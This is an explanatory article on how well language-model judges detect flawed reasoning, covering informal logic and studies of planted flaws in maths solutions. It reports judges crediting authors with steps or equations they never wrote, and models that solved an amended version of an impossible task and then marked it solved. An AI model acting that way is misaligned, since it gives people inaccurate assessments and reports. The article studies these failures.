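# How reliably language models detect flaws in reasoning when they act as judges

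## What counts as a flaw, and what a judge can do with it

A language-model judge is a large language model (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) used to assess a text. The text may be a pupil's solution to a maths problem, a proof, a research paper, a newspaper argument or another model's answer. The judge scores it, ranks it against other texts or criticises it. Researchers began using these judges as a cheap replacement for human raters, and there are now thousands of papers about them.

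Much of what judges assess is reasoning, which is harder to judge than the style of a summary because the judge has to decide whether the conclusion follows from what the author wrote. An argument can omit a claim it depends on and still sound complete, particularly to a reader who knows enough to supply the claim without effort. Language models encode a great deal of knowledge, so they may well fill in missing claims this way.

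### What a judge receives and returns

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, describe the set-up in general terms, following an earlier survey. The judge gets one item to assess, two to compare or a list to rank. It also gets criteria, often as a rubric that sets out what earns and loses marks, and sometimes a reference, such as the correct answer or a model solution. It returns a score, a ranking or a label and, if the prompt asks for them, an explanation and suggestions for improving the text.

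A judge's task can be very narrow. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), the judge receives the last two paragraphs of a model's answer and the reference answer, and returns one digit: 0 if the model said that the question lacked necessary information, 1 if its answer matched the reference, and 2 if its answer did not match. The judge can do this without assessing any of the reasoning steps. That is fine for its purpose, but it means that "a language model graded the solutions" can describe very different amounts of scrutiny.

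People use judges to measure a model's performance, to label or generate data, and to improve other models, either through written feedback or by turning verdicts into rewards during training. When a judge is used to improve another model, its mistakes affect what that model learns. Developers also train specialised models, called process reward models, to score each step of a solution. They use these scores to train other models or to choose among several solutions.

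Many current models work through a problem in a long text before giving an answer. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes these "chains of thought" as streams of synthetic text. The text a judge generates this way before its verdict is its extended reasoning. The user may see all of it, a summary, or only the final digit.

### Premises, conclusions and three kinds of flaw

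The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry defines an argument as premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. This definition covers both proofs and letters to the editor. A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* entry gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device.

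The same entry gives an example that matters more for grading. All popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives there, so he must be a pope. The premises and conclusion were all true in his lifetime, but the argument is invalid because a Vatican gardener could live there too. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so checking the conclusion doesn't show whether the argument is valid. Judging reasoning valid because its final answer is right is called answer confirmation bias.

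Most arguments outside mathematics offer evidence that makes a conclusion likely or reasonable, and are not meant to be deductively valid. Informal logicians judge them by whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. For these arguments, "does not follow" means that the premises give too little support for the conclusion as the author states it.

A missing premise is a claim that the conclusion needs and that neither the argument nor the given facts supply:

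> Tickets cost £12 each.
> So the group paid £60.

Nobody has said how many people were in the group. A missing step is different, because all the premises are there and an inference has dropped out of the chain:

> Five people each bought a £12 ticket and a £3 programme, and six people split the bill equally.
> So each of the six paid £12.50.

The sum is right (five times £15 is £75, and a sixth of that is £12.50), and any reader can recover the working from the page. For the missing premise there is nothing on the page to recover; the reader has to bring something in from outside. Local incoherence is a step that contradicts, or does not follow from, what comes just before it, in a text that otherwise reads well:

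> Sales fell in every month of the spring.
> Because of this growth, the firm hired two more people.

Experimenters often test judges by putting such errors (planted flaws) into sound reasoning, so that they know where each error is and what kind it is. For example, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, removed premises, removed steps and shuffled steps in maths solutions whose final answers stayed correct.

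### One argument, five responses

The argument "The bridge was inspected in May, so it is safe to open" needs at least two further claims, that the inspection found nothing seriously wrong and that nothing has damaged the bridge since. Here are five responses a judge might give when asked to mark, out of ten, how well the reason supports the conclusion.

| Response | What the judge writes | Score |
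| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports the gap | "The argument never says what the inspection found." | 4 |
| Reports the gap and suggests a premise | "It needs the further claim that the inspectors found no serious fault." | 4 |
| Supplies the premise silently | "The bridge passed its inspection in May, so the conclusion follows." | 9 |
| Notices nothing | "Clear and direct. The conclusion follows from the evidence." | 9 |
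| Supplies a false premise | "Engineers only inspect a bridge after repairing it, so it must be safe." | 9 |

The judge that writes "passed" makes a silent repair. It supplies what was missing and credits the author with it, without reporting the gap. The judge that finds the argument clear and direct makes an oversight, because it passes the flaw without detecting that anything was missing. The judge with the theory about repairs makes a worse error than either, because it gives a bad argument a good mark based on a false claim that the author never made.

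All three give a 9, so they can't be told apart by score alone, and the difference probably matters for what to do next. A judge that silently repairs the argument has, in some sense, what it needs to detect the gap, and an instruction to list unstated claims might be enough to make it report the gap. The same instruction may produce nothing, or guesses, from a judge that fails to detect the gap at all. Low scores are ambiguous too, since a 4 might reflect the missing inspection result or a bias against one-sentence arguments.

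A written critique is better evidence. The clearest sign of silent repair is a judge attributing to an author something the author did not write, such as the word "passed", which does not appear in the argument. Sun and colleagues report a real case in which GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution about toy cars and trucks after crediting the student with an equation the student never wrote.

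Often the critique is less helpful than that. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a test of judges on altered reasoning steps, OpenAI's model o4-mini used phrases such as "does not follow" when it caught an altered step, and "directly follows" or "a valid next step" when it let one through. Such bland approval suggests that the model missed the flaw, but it could have written the same thing if it had filled the gap without mentioning it. Even a full record of extended reasoning may leave out what produced the verdict. Sun and colleagues say this about their own transcripts, particularly when the company behind a model releases only summaries.

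A judge can sometimes identify a repair from the answer alone. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes a task in which the stated data cannot all be true. Several Claude models returned exactly the numbers that result from ignoring one gauge reading and solving the rest. A model is unlikely to reach those numbers by accident, so a match identifies the repair even when the reply doesn't explain it. Claude Fable 5.1 repaired the task this way twice but gave a reason only once.

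Arguments in prose rarely have such a fingerprint, but an examiner can ask the judge follow-up questions, such as what the argument says the May inspection found. If the judge answers "no faults", it has read the missing premise into the text. If it answers "the argument does not say", it can detect the gap when asked about it, but it may not have detected it when it gave the 9. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading.

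### Enthymemes and charity

Silent repair can be a fault in a judge, but human readers do it all the time, and conversation would be tedious if they didn't. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer." Readers supply the missing premise, that George is not very strong, and don't mind the omission.

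The usual guide for supplying a missing claim is the principle of charity, which favours the interpretation that makes the argument as credible as possible. In practice this often means adding the weakest premise that connects the reasons to the conclusion. In the bridge example, that premise could be "this inspection found nothing that makes the bridge unsafe, and nothing has changed since". "Every bridge that engineers inspect is safe" would also connect them, but it attributes a much broader claim to the author, one that is easy to refute. *Enthymemes* (2010), a conference paper critical of this policy of least adjustment, describes it as by far the most popular way to choose the missing claim.

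Trudy Govier points out in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that a reader can make any argument valid by adding a premise. If nothing better comes to mind, the reader can add "if the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion". For the bridge, this gives "if the bridge was inspected in May, then it is safe to open". This makes the argument valid but no better, because anyone who doubted the original inference will doubt the new premise for the same reason. This matters for grading because being able to complete an argument is no evidence that the argument was good. A reader who completed every argument this way would find only false premises and never a fallacy, and Govier observes that people who add premises generously do tend to find few fallacies.

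One of her examples shows how a charitable reading can hide a bad inference. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that it would not be shocking to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, and that one could therefore lower the number until it brought population under control. A charitable reader can supply the principle that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. The inference then more or less works, but the reader has replaced a bad inference with a sweeping premise that Hardin may never have held.

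The opposite mistake is to treat everything that an argument takes for granted as a missing premise. The bridge argument also assumes that the bridge exists and that "May" means the same month to writer and reader. Govier reserves the term "missing premise" for claims that fill a gap in the inference, and criticises Irving Copi's well-known textbook for going further. If Al is older than Bill and Bill is older than Charlie, those two premises already guarantee that Al is older than Charlie, but Copi held that the argument needs an extra premise saying that "older than" carries over from one pair to the next. A judge that reported this premise as missing would be flagging a sound inference. Other cases are less clear. Some logicians say that "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" has an implicit premise, while others say the meaning of "bachelor" is enough to support the conclusion,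 so no single list of gaps in ordinary arguments should be treated as beyond dispute.

How much charity an author deserves depends on what the reader is doing. Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons*, argues that people who enter into an argument with someone have a moral duty, other things being equal, to read that person charitably. One reason is respect, since some people cannot express their reasons well, often through no fault of their own, and dismissing them for it is humiliating. Stevens rejects the strong version of charity, which requires the reader to build the best argument available, and holds that the effort a reader owes varies with the type of dialogue. She also limits her case to arguments in which the reader is taking part. Someone marking an essay is not arguing with its author, so extending the duty to graders would need further argument.

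For graders, the more useful distinction is between two purposes for reading an argument. A reader who wants to know whether the bridge is safe should fill in whatever is true and relevant, including information from the inspectors. The philosopher Jonathan Adler defended charity in this spirit, as a way of finding out whether the conclusion is true; Govier discusses his view in *A New Approach to Charity*. A reader who wants to know whether the author has given good reasons has to stay close to what the author wrote. Most grading of reasoning has this second purpose, so a grader who silently repairs the argument is no longer assessing the reasons the author gave.

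### When filling a gap is bad grading

Even a strict grader should let some gaps pass. According to *The Principle of Charity*, a textbook chapter, an unstated premise does no harm when it is too obviously true to need stating, but it is a problem when it is implausible. Arguers sometimes leave out an implausible premise in the hope that nobody will look at it. If one engineer writes the bridge sentence to another, and both have the clean inspection report on their desks, reporting a gap would be pedantic. If the same sentence appears in a public notice and the result of the inspection is in dispute, the gap is the most important thing about it. If the inspectors in fact found cracks, the premise that would rescue the argument is false, and a judge that supplies it helps to mislead people.

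Mathematicians often leave gaps in proofs on purpose. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, describes this practice from interviews with mathematicians about how they referee papers, and referees' habits limit some of these gaps in published papers. A specialist can fill in a missing routine calculation, but a first-year student who leaves out the same calculation may have skipped what the exercise was testing. So whether a missing step is a flaw depends on the readers and the rubric. An experiment that counts every deleted line as an error will count some harmless omissions, unless the instructions tell the judge to mark them down.

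Telling a model to be literal does not always make it literal. *One Scale, Four Texts* (Rovai and Rovai, 2026) examines published schemes for grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. The English text has no retinopathy grade for an eye whose only finding is a hard exudate, a yellow deposit of fat. Its lowest grade requires an eye without any feature of the disease, and the next allows an exudate only alongside other features. Human graders handle such gaps with unwritten conventions, such as choosing the nearest sensible category. Those conventions no longer help when someone turns the text into software or uses it to define training labels.

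Rovai and Rovai then gave defective categories to language models. Models that answered without deliberating silently repaired most of the gaps and overlaps, even when told to read literally. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were much more likely to report the defects. In two of the models tested, deliberation made silent repair less common but did not eliminate it. Applying categories is quite different from grading arguments, so these rates may not carry over. Still, one cannot assume that a rubric prevents silent repair by asking for a literal reading.

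### Measuring detection

Once somebody has settled which items are flawed, two numbers describe how well a judge finds them. The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the judge flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Subtracting one from the other gives the judge's net discrimination:

net discrimination = detection rate − false-positive rate

A judge that flags 90 of 100 flawed items and 50 of 100 sound ones has a detection rate of 90%, but its net discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 90 − 50 = 40 points. A judge that flags 60 of the flawed items and 5 of the sound ones scores 55 points, so it is better at telling flawed items from sound ones. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0 on average. When a test contains equal numbers of flawed and sound items, accuracy is 50%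 plus half the net discrimination, which gives 70% for the 40-point judge and 77.5% for the 55-point one.

A study that includes no sound arguments can show that a judge reports flaws, but not that it can tell flawed arguments from sound ones. Using only a few sound arguments is also a weakness. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of language models that carry notes from past conversations, uses 40, so each false alarm changes the false-positive rate by 2.5 percentage points.

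Experimenters must also decide which of a judge's replies count as flags. If the judge gives marks out of ten, counting anything below 10 as a flag will produce more detections and more false alarms from the same judge than using a cutoff of 6. *The Memory Trap* sorts replies to sound arguments into those that assert flawed reasoning, those that only express doubt, and those that treat the argument as sound. The false-positive rate will depend on whether the replies that only express doubt are counted as flags.

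A judge may also flag a flawed item for the wrong reason, for example by marking down the bridge argument because "May" is vague. For arguments with known fallacies, *The Memory Trap* guards against this by counting a reply as a catch only if it identifies or criticises the flawed reasoning. For maths solutions, it checks only the final verdict, so a reply can count as a catch without naming the error. Localisation means naming the step where the reasoning goes wrong. It is a harder test than flagging, and more useful to whoever has to fix the text.

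Net discrimination weighs both kinds of error equally, which may not suit an editor who loses a day to every false alarm. It also doesn't give the chance that a particular flag is correct, since that depends on how common flaws are in the texts being judged.

### Why agreement with human preferences is a different measure

Developers have mostly validated judges by checking whether their scores correlate with people's scores. Chehbouni and colleagues call this convergent validity, meaning that a new measure is trusted because it correlates with one that people already trust. But choosing a judge by its agreement with people can favor one that detects no flaws. Suppose 20 of 100 arguments lack a premise, and human raters, who read for general quality, approve all 100. A judge that also approves all 100 agrees with the raters every time but has a detection rate of zero. A judge that flags exactly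 the 20 flawed arguments has a perfect net discrimination of 100 points but agrees with the raters only 80% of the time.

Real raters are not usually that careless, but Chehbouni and colleagues give reasons to doubt that human ratings are a reliable standard, even for simpler qualities such as fluency. In SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, people scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies compared model judges against the same ratings, but had the judges score from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, with instructions that defined fluency differently or not at all. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges follow their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse criteria, such as fluency and relevance. If fluency affects scores for reasoning in the same way, judges are most likely to miss flaws in well-written arguments. Human raters who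 like good prose would make the same mistake, which would increase the measured agreement between them and the judges.

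## Grading correct answers reached by broken reasoning

A judge can grade many maths solutions correctly without checking the working, by solving the problem itself and giving full marks if the answers match. Since bad reasoning usually produces a wrong answer, this shortcut gives much the same marks as careful grading on most collections of student work. To build a test on which the shortcut fails, Sun and colleagues took sound maths solutions and broke the reasoning while keeping the final answer right.

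A judge that solves 95% of problems correctly could grade solutions by comparing their final answers with its own, without reading the working. It would pass about 95% of sound solutions and flag nearly every solution with a wrong answer, so it would score well on both groups. But it would flag about 5% of the solutions that reach a right answer through broken reasoning, and only because it had got those problems wrong itself.

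### Four planted flaws

The test has 1,001 flawed items. Nearly half are based on problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, and the rest on harder school competition problems from the MATH collection. Sun and colleagues inserted four kinds of flaw in roughly equal numbers and checked every item by hand.

For the 259 shuffled items, they put the steps of a solution in random order. One problem concerns Jake, who is watching a 52-hour series. He watches for half of Monday, four hours on Tuesday and a quarter of Wednesday, and on Thursday he watches half as much as on those three days together. The question is how many hours he has left for Friday. The shuffled solution runs roughly like this:

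> Monday to Thursday: 22 + 11 = 33 hours. Friday: 52 − 33 = 19 hours.
> Monday to Wednesday: 12 + 4 + 6 = 22 hours.
> Monday: 24 ÷ 2 = 12. Thursday: 22 ÷ 2 = 11. Wednesday: 24 ÷ 4 = 6.

Every line is true and 19 is the right answer, but the solution uses the 22 and the 11 before it has derived them.

The 228 items with a missing step were made by deleting an inference that the solution needs. In one, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find how far he rides between the stops. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the answer as 25 miles. The deleted step subtracted 15 from 40, and it was the only step that used the 15 miles.

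The solutions in the 256 circular items assert the answer without deriving it. In one item, firefighters with a goal of $6,300 raise $2,100 in their first three hours. A valid solution would calculate that they raise $700 an hour and so need nine hours in total. The circular one cites a "Principle of Constant Proportionality" and declares nine hours to be certain. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote these solutions, with instructions to sound authoritative and to hide the lack of logic behind fancy words. The resulting style is easy to recognise, so a judge might mark a solution down for its pompous prose without following the argument.

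Sun and colleagues made the 258 missing-premise items differently, by deleting a fact from the question and leaving the solution unchanged. In an example from their instructions to the judge, the question asks only how many students are catching up on homework. The solution starts from a class of 24, with half reading and a third playing board games, and answers 4. None of those figures is in the question. The judge has to notice that nothing supports the numbers the solution uses, whereas in the earlier argument about £12 tickets, the reader had to supply a number that appeared nowhere.

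Missing premises are also an exception to the reasoning behind the test. A judge that tries to solve the altered question should find that it can't, and so catch the flaw through a shortcut that fails on the other items. It could still go wrong by assuming plausible figures, or by remembering the original question, since both collections are public. It might also notice the gap and still not reject the question. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those, they pointed out the defect, then solved an amended version and marked the task as solved. Sun and colleagues asked their models to solve only intact questions, so the models' near-perfect solving scores don't show how they would have handled a question with a fact missing.

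### What counts as catching a flaw

The prompt tells the judge to act as an expert maths teacher, grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning, and look for errors or logical gaps. Grades run from 0 to 3. An answer gets a 3 if it is accurate and complete or correctly points out that the question is unsolvable, a 2 if it has minor errors, and a 1 if it has significant errors in reasoning, including logical leaps. Worthless answers and solutions with made-up premises get a 0. The prompt also includes six graded examples, all about the homework problem.

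Sun and colleagues counted any grade below 3 as catching the flaw, so a judge that gave Jake's solution a 2 for untidy layout would get the same credit as one that objected to the order of the steps. The detection rates may therefore overstate how often the judges found the actual flaw.

In two control sets of 861 solutions each, the reasoning and the answer are either both right or both wrong. The first set pairs the original questions with their sound solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong solutions in the second set, and the researchers checked them. Judges might have learned to recognise Gemini's style, so Sun and colleagues had it write 240 more wrong solutions in the style of the originals and gave these to five of the judges. Four judges still flagged about 94% or more of them. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 97.4% to 88.75%, so style had probably been helping it, but the lower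 rate is still above any model's rate on faulty solutions with correct answers.

### How the models did

The test covered nine models, from OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. As judges, they each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and flagged at least 97.4% of the wrong answers in the main control set. They did not generally avoid low grades either, as most gave a 1 to the majority of the wrong answers, and Opus 4.7 split its grades almost evenly between 0 and 1.

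Of the solutions with correct answers but broken reasoning, o1 flagged 25.2%, GPT-5 flagged 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.4%, the highest rate. Claude Fable 5 still gave full marks to about one in six. o1's result is closer to that of a hypothetical judge that never reads the working than to that of a careful grader. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

The kind of flaw made a large difference. The nine models caught most of the circular solutions, many of them struggled with shuffled steps, and all of them did poorly on missing steps. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly on missing premises and shuffled steps. Sun and colleagues give exact figures by flaw for three smaller or older models whose weights are public, and the pattern is similar:

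| Planted flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

Some of the success with circular reasoning may be a reaction to the jargon. The missing-premise figures are harder to explain away. These models passed between a quarter and about a third of solutions that rely on numbers the question doesn't give, and it takes little mathematics to notice that a number is missing from a two-line question.

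The nine models also did worse on the competition problems than on the primary-school ones. Lines were shuffled or deleted in the same way in both sets, so judges apparently have more trouble seeing that a step is out of place when the mathematics is harder. That is a reason to expect trouble with research-level proofs, though none of the test items were that difficult. The items were also all mathematics problems with a definite final answer. With an essay on housing policy, a judge has no answer to compute and compare, and Sun and colleagues leave open what form the bias would take there.

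Sun and colleagues also tested a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores each step of a solution separately. They treated a score below 0.5 on any step as a verdict that the solution was flawed. The model failed in much the same way as the judges, although scoring each step might be expected to make it harder to fool with a right answer. They trace this partly to the labels that such models learn from, which often come from other language models. In one common method, a model continues many times from a given step, and the step gets a good label if the continuations tend to reach the right answer. But a strong model can often reach the right answer from a solution with a gap in its reasoning. The step after the gap then gets a good label, and the process reward model learns to accept gaps. If this is right, models that are better at solving problems could produce worse labels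 for training a model to detect flawed reasoning.

### Whether people are better at judging than at solving

The comparison with people starts from Mercier and Sperber's (2011) argument, in *Why do humans reason?*, that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to persuade others and evaluate the arguments others gave them. A listener who accepts bad arguments gets misled, while a speaker can start with a weak argument and improve it if somebody objects. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, therefore expects people to be lazy and biased when they produce arguments but demanding when they evaluate other people's, especially when they disagree with the conclusion.

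Some of the evidence for this comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about cards. About 10% of people solve it alone, but groups who discuss it succeed about 80% of the time, because one member who understands the puzzle can usually convince the rest. In another experiment, three-year-olds tended to believe a character who had seen which way a dog went rather than one who gave a circular reason. Maralee Harrell's *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments* (2011) replies that people without training are generally poor at evaluating arguments, and cites a study in which participants mistook harmless repetition for circularity.

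Sun and colleagues recruited 195 adults in the United States through an online platform and gave them the same rubric and examples as the models. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, with no problem appearing twice. They solved 80.8% of the problems. When grading, they passed 83.1% of the sound solutions and flagged 80.3% of the wrong answers and 74.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer through broken reasoning. Their accuracy on missing steps was close to chance.

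People scored about six points lower at grading these solutions than at solving the problems, while GPT-5 scored more than 40 points lower. This fits the idea that the gap between judging and solving is smaller in people than in models, but people were still worse at judging. Mercier and Sperber's theory may not predict that people would judge better than they solve here. Mercier and Sperber expect arguments to go largely unexamined when everybody accepts the conclusion, and nobody has a reason to dispute a correct answer to a sum.

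The size of the gap is also a poor guide to which grader is better, because it depends on how good the grader is at solving. Fable 5 has a gap of at least 11 points, larger than the human one, and catches more flaws. Since people also marked down more sound solutions than the models did, the fairer comparison is net discrimination. Every model's false-positive rate lay between 3.4% and 9.5%, which gives these ranges:

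| Grader | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 25.2% | 3.4–9.5% | 16–22 points |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% | 3.4–9.5% | 42–48 points |
| Human participants | 74.5% | 16.9% | 58 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 3.4–9.5% | 74–80 points |

Even this comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because the human participants saw only items based on primary-school problems, while the models' figures include the competition problems on which they did worse. The participants were members of the public earning ten cents for each correct item. Mathematics teachers might have caught more of the flaws, though they might also have decided that some didn't justify deducting a mark.

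### Whether full marks could be fair

A teacher could reasonably give Jake's solution full marks, because all the working is there, the arithmetic is right, and students do write their steps in odd places. Henry's solution omits one easy subtraction. If full marks are fair in such cases, part of what Sun and colleagues count as failure is only a difference of opinion about grading.

Professional graders are often lenient when the final answer is correct. *Instructional Strategies that Foster Effective Problem-Solving* (2023) describes a study by Henderson and colleagues in which physics instructors were reluctant to deduct marks from a three-line solution because nothing in it was incorrect. They were willing to deduct marks from a fuller solution that showed its steps, including two mistakes that cancelled out.

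An explicit rubric doesn't necessarily stop graders from crediting reasoning that isn't there. In *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (2017), Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues asked 15 new teaching assistants to grade a brief solution to a problem about whirling a stone on a string. The solution had the right answer but explained nothing, and the assistants gave it 7.07 out of 10 on average. They then graded it again with a rubric that awarded marks for stating and justifying the physical principles involved. The average fell only to 6.07, whereas the researchers gave the solution a 4 using the same rubric. Sixty per cent of the assistants had credited the solution with justifying its principles, though it justified none, and one explained that a student in a hurry "did part of it in his mind".

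DeepSeek-R1 defended Henry's solution in nearly the same terms. It wrote that the student must have "internally used the 15-mile information", called the omission minor and gave a 3. The teaching assistants' grading was also wrong, because their rubric asked for reasoning on the page and they gave marks for reasoning that wasn't there. *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021) reports that a training course also made little difference, and the assistants kept grading mostly for correct physics and correct answers.

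The instructions that Sun and colleagues gave their judges cover some flaws better than others. They are very clear about shuffled steps. One of the six examples is a solution to the homework problem that gets a 1 only because its steps are out of order. GPT-5.4 still gave Jake's solution a 3 after remarking that the order was "not ideal". A teacher may see it that way, but a judge that had just read the example should have followed it and given a 1.

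The instructions are least clear about missing steps. The prompt mentions "logical gaps" and the rubric puts "logical leaps" under a grade of 1, but none of the six examples shows an otherwise sound solution losing marks for an omitted step. The rubric defines a 3 as an accurate and complete answer to the question, and a judge could decide in good faith that Henry's solution meets that definition. The human participants had the same instructions and performed near chance, which suggests that they either found the standard unclear too or missed the gaps.

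Some evidence suggests that clearer wording wouldn't have fixed every judge's performance. Sun and colleagues also gave the three public-weight models a shorter prompt with only two verdicts. It required the judge to mark a solution incorrect if the reasoning contained gaps or leaps, even when the final answer was right. The missing-step figures for those models, between 13.7% and 41.1%, come from the part of the study that used this prompt. A single obvious subtraction is arguably not a gap, but these instructions leave a judge much less room for leniency. The prompt didn't mention the order of steps, so the models' low scores on shuffled solutions are easier to excuse.

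The objection mostly doesn't apply to circular reasoning, but there are exceptions. In the toy-car problem, Jeff owns 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution that GPT-6 Astra passed is full of jargon, but it does state that 20 trucks and twice as many cars add up to 60, which checks the answer without deriving it. GPT-6 Astra was wrong to credit the student with an equation, but a lenient teacher would have given some credit for the check.

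The number of disputed items limits how much the objection can explain. If we exclude all 228 missing-step items and assume that both models missed every one, GPT-5 would have caught about 67% of the remaining flaws and o1 about 33%. These are the best cases, and both are still poor. Excluding the shuffled items as well could remove all of GPT-5's failures, since it missed about 484 items and the two disputed kinds total 487. Even then, o1 would have missed about half of the circular and missing-premise items. So how poorly GPT-5 did depends largely on whether one accepts the example about shuffled steps as binding.

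Full marks are hardest to defend when the question is missing a premise, because the rubric gives a 0 for made-up premises and the prompt includes an example of one. A teacher might suspect that the question was misprinted, but would presumably mention it before giving full marks.

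## Deleted steps, omitted rules and altered steps at known places

In Sun and colleagues' test, the final answers stayed right and many of the flawed solutions contained no false line. Experimenters can also plant a wrong step. *C2-Faith*, by Avni Mittal and Rauno Arike, tests judges on altered steps and deleted steps, using the same 450 maths solutions for both.

The solutions come from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people labelled every step of model-written answers to competition problems. Mittal and Arike kept only solutions in which the annotators had marked every step as correct and as advancing the solution. The median solution has 13 steps. All the changes fall between 30% and 90% of the way through, so a judge can't succeed by reading only the first and last lines.

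### One altered step

For each solution, a language model rewrote one middle step so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. Many edits were tiny, such as changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", or "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but doesn't help a solution that needs 5!. The later steps were unchanged.

In one task, the judge receives the solution up to the altered step and decides whether that step follows. In the other, it receives the whole solution and identifies the first step that doesn't follow or reports that there is none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to measure false positives.

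| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Single step:** detection rate | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| False-positive rate | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Net discrimination | 71.3 points | 65.1 points | 81.6 points |
| **Whole solution:** detection rate | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| False-positive rate | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Net discrimination | 34.4 points | 39.1 points | 53.8 points |
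| Named the altered step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest detection rate when judging a single step, but it also rejects almost three in ten sound steps. When the ranking accounts for these false rejections, DeepSeek-V3.1 comes last and o4-mini comes first.

The false-positive rates on whole solutions are startling, since people had approved every line. Length explains part of this, because a judge that wrongly rejected one step in ten, independently each time, would object to something in about three quarters of 13-step solutions. Some of the objections may also be fair. The annotators marked steps as correct and useful, while the judges had to decide whether each step follows from the previous ones, and a correct step can skip a line of algebra. Even so, a flag from any of these judges on a whole solution is weak evidence that it contains an error.

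The judges were much worse at locating the altered step than at flagging the solution, with success rates 26 to 33 percentage points lower. In 76% to 81% of the solutions they flagged, the step they named was within two steps of the altered one. Their errors averaged 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early, and Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. If so, some of the detections are false alarms about an earlier, sound step, and the share of altered steps that o4-mini detected would be between 68% and 94%.

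Detection also varied with how the step was altered. In the single-step task, o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of the steps in which only a number or an operator had changed, but 81% of those with moderate rewording. This difference is uncertain because only 37 steps were moderately reworded. However, the steps o4-mini caught also contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed, which suggests that a wrong claim in prose is harder to catch than a wrong equation.

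### Deleted steps

For the third task, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps at random. The judges then scored from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning was present. A 3 means that most of the relevant steps are there, and a 2 means that several important ones are missing. The mean scores were:

| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference score |
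| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

When 70% of the middle steps are deleted, the scores are still around 3. Under these rules, a 13-step solution has eight middle steps, so deleting 70% of them removes six and leaves seven of the original 13 steps. A score of 3 is probably too generous for such a solution, but it isn't far off. A 10% deletion removes only one or two steps, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave full marks to 95.1% of those solutions.

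One problem with the design is that a randomly deleted step may be redundant. The annotators' labels reduce this risk by excluding steps that do not advance the solution, but a step that does advance it can still be easy to recover from the next line, so a judge that gives full marks after such a deletion may be right.

Another problem is that the reference scores come from GPT-4.1, which is also one of the judges. It produced them after seeing the original solution and a list of the removed steps. Mittal and Arike argue that this gave GPT-4.1 no obvious advantage, because o4-mini's scores were closer to the references on average at every level of deletion. That is a good response to concerns about favouritism, but it doesn't show that the references are right. A model that has just read a list of deleted steps may deduct marks even for steps the solution didn't need. Errors in the references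 could partly explain why the judges' scores correlated only weakly with them (0.33 at best).

Some of the result doesn't depend on the references being right. Each judge's mean score fell by only 0.6 to 0.9 points between the lightest and heaviest deletions, so the judges did respond to missing steps, but not by much. The most telling comparison is between two average scores that GPT-4.1 gave the solutions with the heaviest deletions, using the same rubric: 2.95 when it saw only the remaining steps and 2.17 when it also saw the deleted ones. It may have scored lower the second time because the prompt drew attention to the deletions, or because it had overlooked the missing steps the first time.

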